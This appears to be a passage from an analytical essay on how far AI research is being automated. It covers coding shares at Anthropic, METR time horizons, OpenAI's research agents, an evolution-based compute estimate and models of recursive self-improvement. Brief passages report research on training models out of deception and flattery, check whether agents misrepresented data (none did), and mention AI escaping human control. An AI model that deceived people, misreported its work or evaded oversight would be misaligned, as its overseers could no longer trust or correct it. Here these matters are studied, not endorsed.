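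Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which Clark wrote with Marina Favaro, reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026. The share was in the low single digits before Anthropic launched its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. Other automatic tools produced some of the remaining code, so people typed less than a fifth. Anthropic's leaders have put Claude's share at 90% or more, but their figure includes scripts and experimental code, while the 80% figure covers only code that goes into production.

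AI's share of the lines of code can be larger than its share of the work, because an engineer who types nothing may still decide what the code should do. Anthropic also reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

Kwa, a researcher at METR, has modeled what faster coding means for research output, in a note that METR (2026) published as his own opinion and with which others there disagree. Let $\beta$ be the share of time a researcher spent on coding before AI, $g$ the factor by which an hour of coding has sped up, and $\sigma$ a measure of how easily extra code can make up for less of the other work. Output then rises by a factor of

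$$U = \bigl[\beta\, g^{\,\sigma-1} + (1-\beta)\bigr]^{1/(\sigma-1)}.$$

Suppose coding used to take up half of researchers' time and is now eight times as fast. (The numbers are illustrative, since merging eight times as much code isn't the same as coding eight times as fast.) Output rises by a factor of 1.8 if code can't replace other work at all ($\sigma = 0$), 2.2 if $\sigma = 0.5$, and 4.5 if $\sigma = 2$.

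If every research result needed a fixed amount of code, even instant coding could only double the amount this researcher wrote, because the other half of the work would take as long as before. Code output rose eightfold, so either the extra code does replace some other work, or much of it is code that nobody would previously have bothered to write. As an example of the second, Anthropic reports that in April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge thought the job would have taken a person four years.

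Employees estimate a much larger benefit from AI than outsiders have measured. In a March 2026 poll of 130 Anthropic research staff, the median answer was that they produced about four times as much with the company's best model as they would have without AI. By the autumn, users of its best internal model reported a factor of about twelve, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR's investigation, which collected those answers through interviews and informal polls, found that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen only 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Some AI help was already available before that October, so the baselines differ, but this can hardly explain the whole gap. The staff probably overestimate the help they get, and much of it may go into work that wasn't holding up progress. METR (2026) had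 already dismissed an earlier Anthropic staff survey as little evidence of risk, citing its small sample, its framing and how hard it is to answer such questions accurately.

### Experiments with a fixed goal

Whenever Anthropic releases a model, it gives the model code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while passing the same correctness checks. The model rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 averaged a speedup of about 3×. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52×. Anthropic estimates that a skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4×.

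Anthropic warns against reading the 52 as a speedup of real training, because it depends on how wasteful the starting code was. By comparison, AlphaEvolve's better rule for multiplying matrices cut Gemini's training time by 1%. Comparing the models with each other is more informative, since they all started from the same code. Over eleven months, their results went from slightly worse than what a person achieves in half a day or a day to far better. Anthropic doesn't say how far a person would get in a month.

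Models have quickly become better at reproducing published research. CORE-Bench tests whether a model can reproduce a paper's results using the original code and data. Success rates rose from roughly 20% in 2024 to nearly 100% fifteen months later. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers gave machines an even chance of being able to replicate a machine-learning study by 2035. That date now looks far too late, even though CORE-Bench is easier than replicating a study from the written paper alone.

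Tests of this kind quickly become too easy. The yearly AI Index from Stanford's institute for AI (Stanford HAI, 2026) notes that models master evaluations in months that were meant to challenge them for years. RE-Bench, a 2024 benchmark that compared agents with human experts on seven research-engineering problems under time limits, is now mainly of historical interest. Agents have since beaten expert results in several such contests, including one to speed up the training of a model about as capable as GPT-2.

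### METR's time horizons

METR times skilled people on tasks, most of them in software, and gives the same tasks to AI systems. A system's time horizon is how long people take on tasks that the system completes 50% of the time. In Anthropic's account of these results, Claude Opus 3 had a horizon of about four minutes in March 2024, Claude Sonnet 3.7 about an hour and a half a year later, and Claude Opus 4.6 twelve hours a year after that. The horizon doubled three times in the last of those years, which agrees with the current estimate that it doubles roughly every four months.

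METR gave only a lower bound for Mythos Preview, "at least" 16 hours, because the model was at the upper end of what METR's tasks could measure. A test made mostly of shorter tasks can't distinguish a system that could work for two days from one that could work for two weeks, so it can't track the trend beyond this point.

A horizon of 16 hours also doesn't mean that people can leave the system alone for 16 hours, because half of the attempts fail. At a success rate of 80%, METR's result for an early version of Mythos was 3.1 hours. METR draws an S-shaped curve through results like these, which can be written as

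$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^k},$$

where $t$ is the length of the task, $h$ the time horizon and $k$ a number that sets how steeply success falls. With $h = 16$ hours and a success rate of 80% at 3.1 hours, $k$ is about 0.85, and the model would succeed 99% of the time only on tasks of about four minutes. That is a long way to stretch a curve, and faults in a few tasks could easily distort it. But it shows why a long horizon and a constant need for supervision can go together. Where a computer can check the result, as in the training-code task, an agent can fail repeatedly at little cost. Elsewhere a person has to find the failures.

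### Research tasks at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines the research intern that the company announced in September 2026 as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI measured how its agents do on the tasks its own researchers give them, using an AI classifier to judge whether each task had succeeded and to estimate how long it would have taken a person. Over the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks estimated to take a person four to eight hours.

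A later update from OpenAI gives the share of tasks that agents completed on their own. Between March and October 2026, the share rose from 23% to 46% for tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. An agent that finishes a day's work unaided about a third of the time still fits OpenAI's definition of an intern, which allows for human direction, but it is still far from being able to build AGI.

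These rates are also much lower than METR's horizons suggest. The best models succeed half the time on METR tasks of 16 hours or more, but OpenAI's agents, working alone, succeeded on just under half of tasks of two to four hours. The figures cover different models, and researchers may delegate harder tasks as the agents improve. Still, Naam's complaint that benchmarks favor clear-cut tasks seems right, because real assignments are often vague and depend on unwritten knowledge.

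The update also breaks the results down by type of task. Owen's interviews from 2024 make an interesting comparison, although his categories don't match OpenAI's exactly:

| Task at OpenAI | Agents' unaided success | Nearest category in Owen's study | Owen's rating in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% | Monitoring training runs | Easier to automate |
| Launching training runs | 35% | Organizing training on many chips | Unclear |
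| Writing code to run and serve models | 25% | Performance engineering | Unclear |

Eight researchers seem to have predicted fairly well which of these jobs would be automated first. The low figure for serving code is evidence that AI has not yet mastered all kinds of programming, particularly work in large systems where a small change can affect other parts.

OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answers were 30% of their team's computing power or, in a separate question, 40% of its staff. If a team with agents and 60% of its staff is as productive as a full team without agents, each person with agents does the work of about 1.7 people without them ($1/0.6$). This estimate assumes that people are interchangeable and relies on answers about hypothetical trades, which are unreliable. It is still far closer to METR's estimate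 of progress at Anthropic than to the factor of twelve that Anthropic's staff reported.

### The share of research that Claude leads

Eleven days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). To get this number, the company sorted the work into types, rated how far AI had taken over each type, and combined the ratings into an index. The ratings follow a six-step scale from Epoch AI (胡, 2026, *AI正自主制造下一代AI？*, a Chinese news report). In August 2026, more than 90% of the work was at least at the fourth step, where AI collaborates with people, but Claude wasn't fully autonomous in any of it. In February, Claude had led less than 1% of the work.

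An index of this kind can exaggerate sudden change, so the rise from 1% to 26% in six months may have been more gradual than it appears. If Claude does a little more of some type of work each month, the index stays the same until Claude counts as leading that type, and then the whole type is added at once. Anthropic's own models did the rating, and the company acknowledges that they may share the blind spots of the models they rate. It also says that other laboratories' figures aren't comparable with its own, because there is no agreed method.

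The closest thing to an outside check is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Over eleven weeks, METR saw internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. Its findings are compatible with a supervised Claude leading a quarter of the work, but that isn't their emphasis. According to passages in Mowshowitz's newsletter post *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, AI was speeding up research mainly by assisting people, with some signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more, and the doubled pace of progress refers to "well-specified tasks". CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reports that METR found AI couldn't yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important stages of training a model.

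METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August report, agrees with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. So the outside reviewers think AI's contribution to research is large, and possibly larger than Anthropic had said, but they still describe a laboratory that people run.

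### Research projects with a score

Companies have also let agents run whole projects. In April 2026 Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise the training of a stronger one. The agents proposed hypotheses, tested them and shared their findings. *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) presents this approach as a way to help safety research keep up with the models.

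Their progress had a natural measure. Let $P_0$ be how well the weak supervisor does by itself, $P_1$ how well the strong model does after training on correct answers, and $P$ how well it does after training under the weak supervisor. The share of the gap that a method recovers is

$$\frac{P - P_0}{P_1 - P_0}.$$

Two human researchers recovered about 23% in roughly a week, or perhaps 80 hours of combined work. The agents recovered 97% in 800 hours of combined work, about ten times as long, and used about \$18,000 of computing. That works out to about \$22.50 an hour, much cheaper than human researchers.

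The result didn't carry over cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic sells. People had also chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric. But the agents designed every experiment themselves, while in the training-code task they do little more than rewrite code and time it.

A second experiment, published in August, partly addressed the problem of carrying results over to other models. Claude had to find ways of training models out of ten bad habits, such as deception and flattering the user, without making them less capable. Anthropic reports that Claude found fixes for all ten. The best fixes also worked on tests that the Claude agents hadn't seen and on models more than four times as large as those the agents had practiced on. On deception, Claude closed 85% of the gap between the original model and a perfect score, while human researchers closed 20%. In its technical paper, Anthropic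 describes the human side of this comparison as ideas from experienced researchers. Claude arrived at its methods by repeated testing, so part of its lead may come from having had more attempts.

Both experiments were self-reported and concerned safety, where a company has good reasons to publish its successes. The results are still impressive. An agent that can propose and test its own ideas until a score goes up is doing much more than programming, and Clune's search algorithms needed far more attempts to do anything similar. However, the agents didn't have to decide what the score should be.

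### Two research questions without a score

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on research that had no preset score to improve. They took the central research questions from two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but weren't yet public. An agent got one question, six days, \$3,000 worth of model use and credits for graphics chips, and had to write a paper good enough for the conference. The original authors then graded it. Because the answers weren't on the internet, the agent couldn't look them up or remember them from training. The graders were hard to fool because they had spent months on the same question.

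One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how well people can control them. The other was how to detect when the data fed to a model for tabular data has drifted from the kind it was built for. Both agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8.

The authors scored the papers 2 and 1 out of 6, a "reject" and a "strong reject". One grader called the methods "bizarre". The other objected that the agent had tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal existed.

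The agents did better at the engineering, the part of the work that most resembles ordinary programming. They reviewed the literature, repaired crashing GPU servers, ran hundreds of experiments and produced finished documents. They overcame every technical obstacle except a bug in the agent software. Kirgis and colleagues had surveyed their own collaborators beforehand, and nine of the eleven who answered the relevant question had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

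Both authors found the agents' early hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own first ideas. But the agents tested them on small, hand-picked or artificial data, got weak results and gave up on them. The agent working on personas had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other considered and discarded six approaches within fourteen hours, then spent most of the remaining time writing a paper that presented its failure as a negative result. Both used less than half of their budgets for model calls.

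The agents' research was poor, but Kirgis and colleagues found no case of an agent hiding or misrepresenting data to make its paper more convincing, even though a more exciting claim might have got a better review.

To check whether the agent software was to blame, they repeated the table-data project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own software. This agent improved on the earlier attempt by finding a real data set of the right kind. But it spent its \$3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out ideas, and had little left to test the best one properly. Its paper had most of the same faults.

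Two questions are a very small sample, and the graders knew that a machine had written the papers. The agents had six days, while the authors had months. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of them are known for doubting that self-improving AI will soon escape human control, which could have affected how they designed the test. They also couldn't use Anthropic's strongest model, which the company had deliberately limited in frontier AI research. A stronger model might well do better. But lack of resources probably doesn't explain these failures, because a good experimenter with that much unspent money would have run a larger test before giving up.

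Agents therefore did better than people on the safety projects that came with a score, and much worse on the two questions that had no score. The studies differ in other ways, including who ran them, but the pattern fits what OpenAI and METR found.

### AI research beside other paid work

To show that AI research is being automated ahead of other jobs, somebody would have to give the same agents comparable projects from many professions and have people in those professions grade the results. Data on how customers use AI is weaker evidence. In an Economic Index report, Anthropic estimates how much of each occupation Claude can perform, based on which tasks people use it for, how often it succeeds and how important each task is to the job. By this measure, Claude covers a large part of the work in occupations such as data entry and database design. It succeeds less often on longer tasks, as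 agents do in the research tests.

These estimates don't show whether an employer would accept the finished work. They also depend on what customers have tried. eWeek's *Anthropic's AI Usage Study* reports that coding made up about 44% of the traffic from businesses and developers who connect their own software to Claude. Administrative tasks were also common, while education and creative work were much rarer.

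Data entry is routine and database design takes expertise, but the results of both are fairly easy to check. If Claude already covers much of these jobs, AI is not taking over AI research ahead of other occupations. Some AI research tasks are of a kind that AI does well in any occupation.

A comparison with app development supports this. Kirgis and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by some of the same researchers, in which a similar agent with an older model built an iPhone app and shipped it without help. App development is ordinary paid work, and the agent did it with a weaker model than the ones that failed at research. This is only one app, and shipping it is a lower bar than impressing a conference reviewer. Still, if AI research were unusually easy for machines, we would expect the opposite result.

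The evidence partly supports the claim that AI research is narrower and will be automated earlier. The engineering seems closer to being automated than most other work, but the job as a whole doesn't, because it also includes some of the work that AI does worst.

The lead in engineering could come from the nature of the work or from where the laboratories put their effort. Programming has clear feedback and plentiful examples, but AI companies have also trained their models on it harder than on almost anything else. Both explanations fit the current evidence, and nobody has tested them at scale by putting as much effort into another occupation. If effort is the main cause, AI systems could catch up quickly at legal or accounting work once somebody collected the data, but they would still lag if the nature of the work matters more.

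The uneven results within AI research are a little more informative. Companies want an automated researcher at least as much as an automated programmer, and they can train on records of their own research. If effort were all that mattered, AI systems should be much better at the open-ended part of AI research than at open-ended work in other fields, but the two rejected papers give no evidence of this. A large part of the reason is probably that open-ended research has no automatic score, which is a property of the work and not of the effort put into automating it. The code figures therefore don't show that AI research is inherently easy to automate.

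### Choosing problems and judging results

Researchers at Anthropic who expect rapid automation agree that the largest gaps are in choosing goals. They say people are still better at research taste, which includes choosing problems and deciding which results to trust. At OpenAI, people set the research priorities and decide which ideas to pursue, and high-level planning made up a minimal share of what its coding agents wrote between January and August 2026. That could mean that the agents plan badly, or that researchers don't want to delegate these decisions.

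Anthropic has tried to measure a small part of this judgment. It looked through records of researchers working with Claude on open-ended problems and found 129 moments where the researcher was about to take an unhelpful direction. It showed various Claude models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another Claude, which could see how the session had ended, compared each suggestion with what the researcher had done. In November 2025 it judged the best model's suggestion to be better 51% of the time. By April 2026 the figure was 64%.

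The test favors the models because Anthropic chose moments when the researcher had made a poor decision. On a separate set of 127 moments when the researcher's next step was already strong, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. The two results can be combined. If a fraction $f$ of a researcher's decisions are of the poor kind, a model that made all of them would beat the researcher in a share

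$$0.64f + 0.20(1-f)$$

of cases. This is more than half only if $f$ is above about 68%. Few researchers go wrong in two out of three decisions, so handing over every decision would probably make the research worse. A model that spoke up only at the bad moments would help a lot, but somebody has to recognize those moments without knowing how the story ends. The rise from 51% to 64% is still real progress on a skill that people often assume will be the last to go.

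AI systems may be getting better at judging research results faster than at deciding what to do about them. In the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues, the agents had to submit their drafts to AI reviewers. One reviewer was a copy of the agents' model that saw only the finished paper. Across fifteen rounds it never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the objections that the human experts raised later. But it listed them among many minor complaints and rated the papers less harshly than the experts did. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, when they should have started again with a better idea. They also gave too much weight to the one outside reviewing tool that recommended accepting early drafts.

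If AI reviewers can tell good research from bad, developers could use their verdicts as a reward to train models on open-ended research, much as they now train them on programming. The experiment doesn't show whether AI reviewers can do this, because both papers were bad, and a reviewer that rejected everything would have given the same verdicts. A useful next test would be to give the reviewers the human authors' papers as well, without telling them who wrote each one.

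## What it costs to run the builder

An AI system that judged research as well as the best scientists would still have to run experiments, which cost money. This running cost is $R$, the amount by which an AGI can cost more than its builder. Evolution is the best guide to the size of $R$ for a blind search.

### The argument from evolution

Clune's precedent for a simple builder was evolution, which shows that a process without any understanding can produce intelligence if it has enough computation. *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) separates two conclusions that people draw from this. The first is that intelligence can't be extremely hard to produce, since a blind process produced it, so engineers will probably succeed too, by whatever method. The second, which is the only one about a builder, is that engineers could repeat what evolution did if they had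 fast enough computers. Both assume that evolution didn't need extraordinary luck.

### Our own existence as evidence

Everyone who asks how easily intelligence evolves lives on a planet where it did evolve. This would be true whether most planets with life eventually produce intelligence or only one in $10^{1000}$ ever does. Philosophers call this an observation selection effect, and it makes our existence biased evidence about how easily intelligence evolves.

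How much to correct for the bias is unsettled. Shulman and Bostrom give an example in which God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people in numbered rooms if it lands heads, or a thousand if it lands tails. You find yourself in one of the first ten rooms. Under the *self-sampling assumption*, you reason as if you were a random pick from all the people who exist. You were certain to be in one of those rooms if the coin landed heads, but had only a 1% chance if it landed tails, so the probability of heads is $1/(1+0.01)$, or about 99%. Under the *self-indication assumption*, your existence is also evidence for the outcome with more people. Tails is then 100 times as likely as heads before you see your room number, and seeing it brings the odds back to even.

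Applied to evolution, the self-indication assumption makes it practically certain that intelligence evolves on more than one planet in $10^{1000}$, because there would be $10^{1000}$ times as many observers like us if it evolved easily than if it were that rare. Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge that some people will object to drawing such a strong conclusion about biology from almost no biological evidence. Under the self-sampling assumption alone, our existence doesn't favor either case, so we have to judge from the details of evolutionary history.

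The evidence from other animals is moderately encouraging. The selection effect guarantees that our ancestors took every necessary step, but not that other animals became clever too. Octopuses use tools, and our last common ancestor with them was a tiny wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago. Crows and elephants also developed their intelligence separately from ours. Getting from a primitive nervous system to a fairly clever animal is therefore probably not very hard. But the common ancestor already had a nervous system, which evolved only once, and nobody knows whether evolution could extend an octopus's kind of intelligence to the human level.

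The timing also limits how much luck was involved. Call a step hard if it would normally take longer than the whole period in which Earth can support life. The chance of completing $n$ hard steps by time $t$ is proportional to $t^n$. If Earth can support life for 5.5 billion years and 1.1 billion of them remain, then among planets that complete seven hard steps in time, the share that finish as early as Earth did is

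$$\left(\frac{4.4}{5.5}\right)^{7} \approx 21\%.$$

If there were many more hard steps than that, our early arrival would be a remarkable coincidence. Under the same model, it is unlikely that more than one hard step has occurred in the six million years since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees.

Imitating evolution would take far more computing if intelligence rarely evolves. If one suitable planet in a million produces intelligence, a faithful simulation would need about a million planets' worth of computing on average. But the unlikely steps may have been in chemistry or geology, which a programmer can skip.

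### Evolution's computing bill

Shulman and Bostrom estimated the computing power required by counting neurons. About $10^{19}$ insects with brains like those of fruit flies would have $10^{24}$ neurons, which they rounded up to $10^{25}$ to include other animals. They calculated that simulating a billion years of these neurons' activity in one year would take between $10^{31}$ and $10^{44}$ operations a second, depending on how much detail each simulated neuron needs. (By the figures they list, the low end should be about $10^{34}$.) The fastest supercomputer at the time performed $10^{16}$ operations a second.

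Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecaster, made a similar estimate in her 2020 report on "biological anchors", which uses facts about brains to guess how much computing it would take to train an AI system that transforms the world. Epoch AI lists six of these anchors, and the largest is all the computation that nervous systems have done since the first neurons. Cotra assumed that about $10^{21}$ creatures were alive at any time and that the average one had the nervous system of a nematode, a tiny worm. Together they performed about $10^{25}$ operations a second, for roughly $10^{16}$ seconds:

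$$10^{25} \times 10^{16} = 10^{41}\ \text{operations}.$$

One of the largest published estimates for a training run is Epoch AI's figure of about $5 \times 10^{26}$ operations for Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in 2025. The ratio is

$$\frac{10^{41}}{5 \times 10^{26}} = 2 \times 10^{14},$$

so evolution used as much computation as 200 trillion such runs. Newer models have probably used more than Grok 4, but a run ten times as large would take only one zero off the ratio. If one run costs \$500 million (an assumed figure), repeating evolution would cost \$$10^{23}$, or about a billion times what the world economy produces in a year.

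The computing used to train AI models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, according to figures collected in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026). At that rate, in a little over twenty years a single training run would use as much computing as evolution did. But this growth has relied on rapid increases in spending, which can't continue for that long.

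Nearly all of the computation goes into evolving a brain that can learn, rather than into the learning itself. Cotra estimates that a human brain performs $10^{15}$ operations a second, so the first twenty years of life take about $6 \times 10^{23}$ operations. Grok 4's training used about 800 times as many. If that estimate for the brain is about right, a team with a learning method as good as a child's would already have enough computing power to run it. Turing's plan for a child machine relied on people to find the method, so it avoided most of the computation that evolution needed.

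### What could shrink the bill

Evolution was a wasteful way to produce intelligence, because it wasn't aiming at intelligence. Much of its work went into other things, such as the endless contest between parasites and immune systems. It kept producing mutations that had always been lethal. Bigger brains use more energy and take longer to mature, so natural selection often worked against them. Engineers could avoid all of this, but Shulman and Bostrom couldn't say how much they would save. They suggested that it might be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude (factors of ten). Applied to Cotra's figure, this range covers every possible answer:

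| Saving over evolution | Operations left | Equivalent in Grok 4 runs |
|---|---|---|
| None | $10^{41}$ | 200 trillion |
| 5 orders of magnitude | $10^{36}$ | 2 billion |
| 10 orders of magnitude | $10^{31}$ | 20,000 |
| 25 orders of magnitude | $10^{16}$ | Far less than one |

The last row is hard to believe, since it means a single modern AI chip could evolve a human-level mind in about ten seconds. Shulman and Bostrom themselves doubted that the savings would be large enough to make the method practical.

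Better algorithms should also reduce the computation needed. In their review of the evolution anchor, Ahuja and Schmidt note that Cotra's report assumes the network designs and algorithms of 2020. Most published estimates of how fast AI training has become more efficient range from threefold to tenfold a year. Six years at those rates would multiply efficiency by between 700 and a million, but methods for training language models may not help at all with evolving a brain. Replacing random changes with informed suggestions, as AlphaEvolve does, would reduce the computation further.

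But the estimate also leaves out the world the brains lived in, which evolution did not have to simulate. Shulman and Bostrom thought that a simple artificial environment designed to reward reasoning would probably work better than a copy of nature. If they were wrong, the computation needed to simulate a realistic world could cancel much of the saving. Using robots in the real world would avoid that computation, but it might take millions of years.

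### How experiments limit an automated researcher

An automated AI researcher would start from what people already know, so it would not need to repeat evolution. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) estimates that the chips needed to train a leading model could then run hundreds of thousands of copies of it. But the first automated researchers might be slow. If each needed thousands of seconds to do what an expert does in one, ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand experts.

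Those copies all need chips for their experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing power in 2024 went into experiments and other work that didn't directly produce a released model. The copies also need chips to run. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run coding models internally had grown a hundredfold in six months.

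A standard formula from economics shows how much the shortage of chips matters. Let $N$ be the number of researchers and $E$ the computing power available for experiments, both as multiples of today's level. If the two are equally important today, the pace of research is

$$P = \left[\tfrac{1}{2}N^{\rho} + \tfrac{1}{2}E^{\rho}\right]^{1/\rho}, \qquad \rho = \frac{\sigma - 1}{\sigma},$$

where $\sigma$ measures how easily one input can replace the other. With $\sigma = 2$ they replace each other easily, and with $\sigma = 0.1$ hardly at all. Suppose automation multiplies the number of researchers by 1,000 and the number of chips stays the same. Then

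$$\sigma = 2:\quad P = \left[\tfrac{1}{2}\sqrt{1000} + \tfrac{1}{2}\right]^{2} \approx 266,$$

$$\sigma = 0.1:\quad P = \left[\tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 1000^{-9} + \tfrac{1}{2}\right]^{-1/9} \approx 1.08.$$

In the first case research becomes 266 times as fast. In the second it speeds up by 8%, and a million times as many researchers would do no better. Extra chips help much more in the second case if the extra researchers are already there:

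| Change in inputs | Pace with easy substitution | Pace with almost none |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 times the researchers | 266 | 1.08 |
| 10 times the chips | 4.3 | 1.08 |
| Both | 302 | 10.8 |

Assuming easy substitution seems too optimistic at this scale. By the same formula, a thousand times as many researchers would work 250 times as fast as today without running any experiments. But AI researchers learn most of what they know by trying things. Still, $\sigma = 0.1$ may be too low, because good researchers can often find a cheaper experiment that answers the same question.

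Nobody has a reliable estimate of $\sigma$. Cunningham and colleagues describe the main attempt to measure it as inconclusive. They suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. The formula gives a 46% gain from twice the researchers if $\sigma = 2$ and 8% if $\sigma = 0.1$, so even rough answers would help estimate $\sigma$.

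Eth and Davidson think automated researchers could work around much of the shortage of computing power. Better software reduces the computation each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more of them. Researchers can also test ideas on small models and extrapolate to larger ones, as OpenAI did when it predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. A large staff of automated researchers could check every design for mistakes before running it and stop each run as soon as the result is clear.

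Small experiments can be misleading, though, because an idea that works only at large scale looks like a failure in a small test. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that algorithms have improved faster for large models than for small ones, by about 2.5-fold a year compared with 1.5-fold. But researchers may have found so many large-scale methods only because their supply of chips kept growing. With a fixed supply, they might look for methods that work at smaller scales.

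### Whether improvements outrun diminishing returns

The formula treats the number of researchers as fixed, but better software lets the same chips run more of them. Those researchers improve the software further, but each improvement is harder to find than the last. Eth and Davidson measure the balance between these two effects with $r$, the number of times software doubles in capability each time cumulative research effort doubles. Making software twice as efficient counts as one doubling, and so does a new ability that adds the same amount of useful thinking.

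Each new doubling of the software needs $2^{1/r}$ times as much work as the one before, but there are twice as many researchers to do it. So each doubling takes

$$2^{\,1/r - 1}$$

times as long as the last. If $r$ is above 1, progress accelerates, and if it is below 1, progress slows down. Suppose the first doubling takes one month. With $r = 0.7$, the next ones take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, and the software still becomes about 30 times as good within a year. With $r = 3$, they take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days. Taken literally, this would lead to infinite progress in under three months, but $r$ has to fall eventually as software approaches physical limits.

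To estimate $r$, Eth and Davidson compared how fast software had improved with how fast research effort had grown. For computer vision, the best-studied case, they cite an estimate of 1.4, with a likely range of 0.8 to 2.4. Central estimates for other areas ranged from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. These estimates measure efficiency and miss most new abilities, so Eth and Davidson raised their best guess to between 1 and 4. They then lowered it to between 0.5 and 2 because past progress came with a growing supply of chips, while their scenario holds the supply fixed.

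The final range includes values above and below 1, so it doesn't settle whether progress would accelerate. They call an acceleration "at least decently likely" and stress how uncertain they are. Training time is another obstacle, since a leading model can take months to train. They reply that developers could use part of each gain in efficiency to shorten the next run. For example, if training became 30 times as efficient, developers could cut the run to a third of its length and still train the model with ten times as much effective computing.

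A builder doesn't need $r$ to be above 1, because it can stop once it reaches AGI. Suppose the first automated researchers are ten doublings short of AGI and run on a cluster of chips that costs \$10 billion a year (both figures are invented). With $r = 3$, the ten doublings take less than three months and cost about \$2 billion. With $r = 0.7$, they take four and a half years and cost \$45 billion. A large company could afford either. But if AGI were twenty doublings away, the slower case would take 91 years and cost more than \$900 billion.

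### Limits on working in parallel

More researchers help only if there is useful work for all of them to do at the same time. Trammell, the head of economics at Epoch AI, argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026) that most models of AI progress ignore this limit. In Trammell's example, no number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test improvements, probably over several rounds.

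AI research has the same problem. Some calculations in training have to wait for earlier ones, so more chips allow more experiments at once but don't make each one finish sooner. The researchers also have to learn from each other's results and avoid repeating each other's work. Trammell expects software to be much better at this than people, since copies can share code and experiment logs without years of training. But he sees this as a large one-time gain, and a fast-growing population of researchers could use it up.

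He distinguishes three cases. If methods for dividing up research improve at least as fast as the supply of researchers grows, the usual models are right. If they improve more slowly than that but faster than the technology as a whole, progress still accelerates, but later. If they improve more slowly than the technology as a whole, automation may speed up progress without making it accelerate indefinitely. Nobody knows which case applies, and we can't infer it from past growth rates, because the difficulty of dividing up research mattered less when researchers were scarce.

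One early experiment suggests that extra effort from AI agents soon stops producing gains. METR had agents speed up the training of a small language model, a task where human effort costs roughly \$2,500 for each 1% of improvement. Cunningham and colleagues report that the agents found cheap improvements at first, but their progress leveled off after a few thousand dollars per run. The curve comes from a single run, and agents without new ideas would level off however well they divided the work. Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of agents the same problem and a fixed amount of time, which would test his limit more directly.

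### How strong the feedback is now

Cunningham and colleagues also asked whether AI is already speeding up its own development enough to keep progress accelerating without more people or chips. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Let $g_A$ be the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency, $g_R$ the growth rate of research effort, and $u$ the proportional increase in research effort from one more point on the index. Acceleration sustains itself if

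$$\frac{g_A}{g_R} \times u \times 6.5 > 1.$$

The 6.5 is the number of points a model gains when its training becomes about 2.7 times as efficient. Efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, so the first factor is about 1. One more point would have to make research about 15% ($1/6.5$) more productive.

The actual gain seems to be smaller. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when it wasn't clear that AI helped engineers at all. Spread over 16 points, the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported is

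$$\frac{\ln 4}{16} \approx 0.087,$$

or about 9% a point. Even this is probably too high, partly because the staff's own work is only one of the inputs to research.

To meet the threshold over those 16 points, AI would have had to make research almost 12 times as productive ($e^{16/6.5}$). Users of Anthropic's best internal model later claimed a gain of about that size, but METR's findings suggest a much smaller one.

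Two of the paper's authors, Cunningham and Parker Whitfill, called the calibration "very loose" in a July 2026 note for METR and said they couldn't rule out a substantial acceleration. The gain per point also seems to be rising. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models a similar threshold and shows that AI development could cross it before anyone noticed progress speeding up. Fast progress alone wouldn't prove that AI development had crossed it.

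A builder that misses the threshold can still be practical. The threshold assumes a fixed supply of chips, but an AI company can use the revenue from better models to buy more. As long as someone was willing to pay, automated research could then continue to AGI even if it couldn't sustain itself on the original hardware.

### When the builder is the cheaper route

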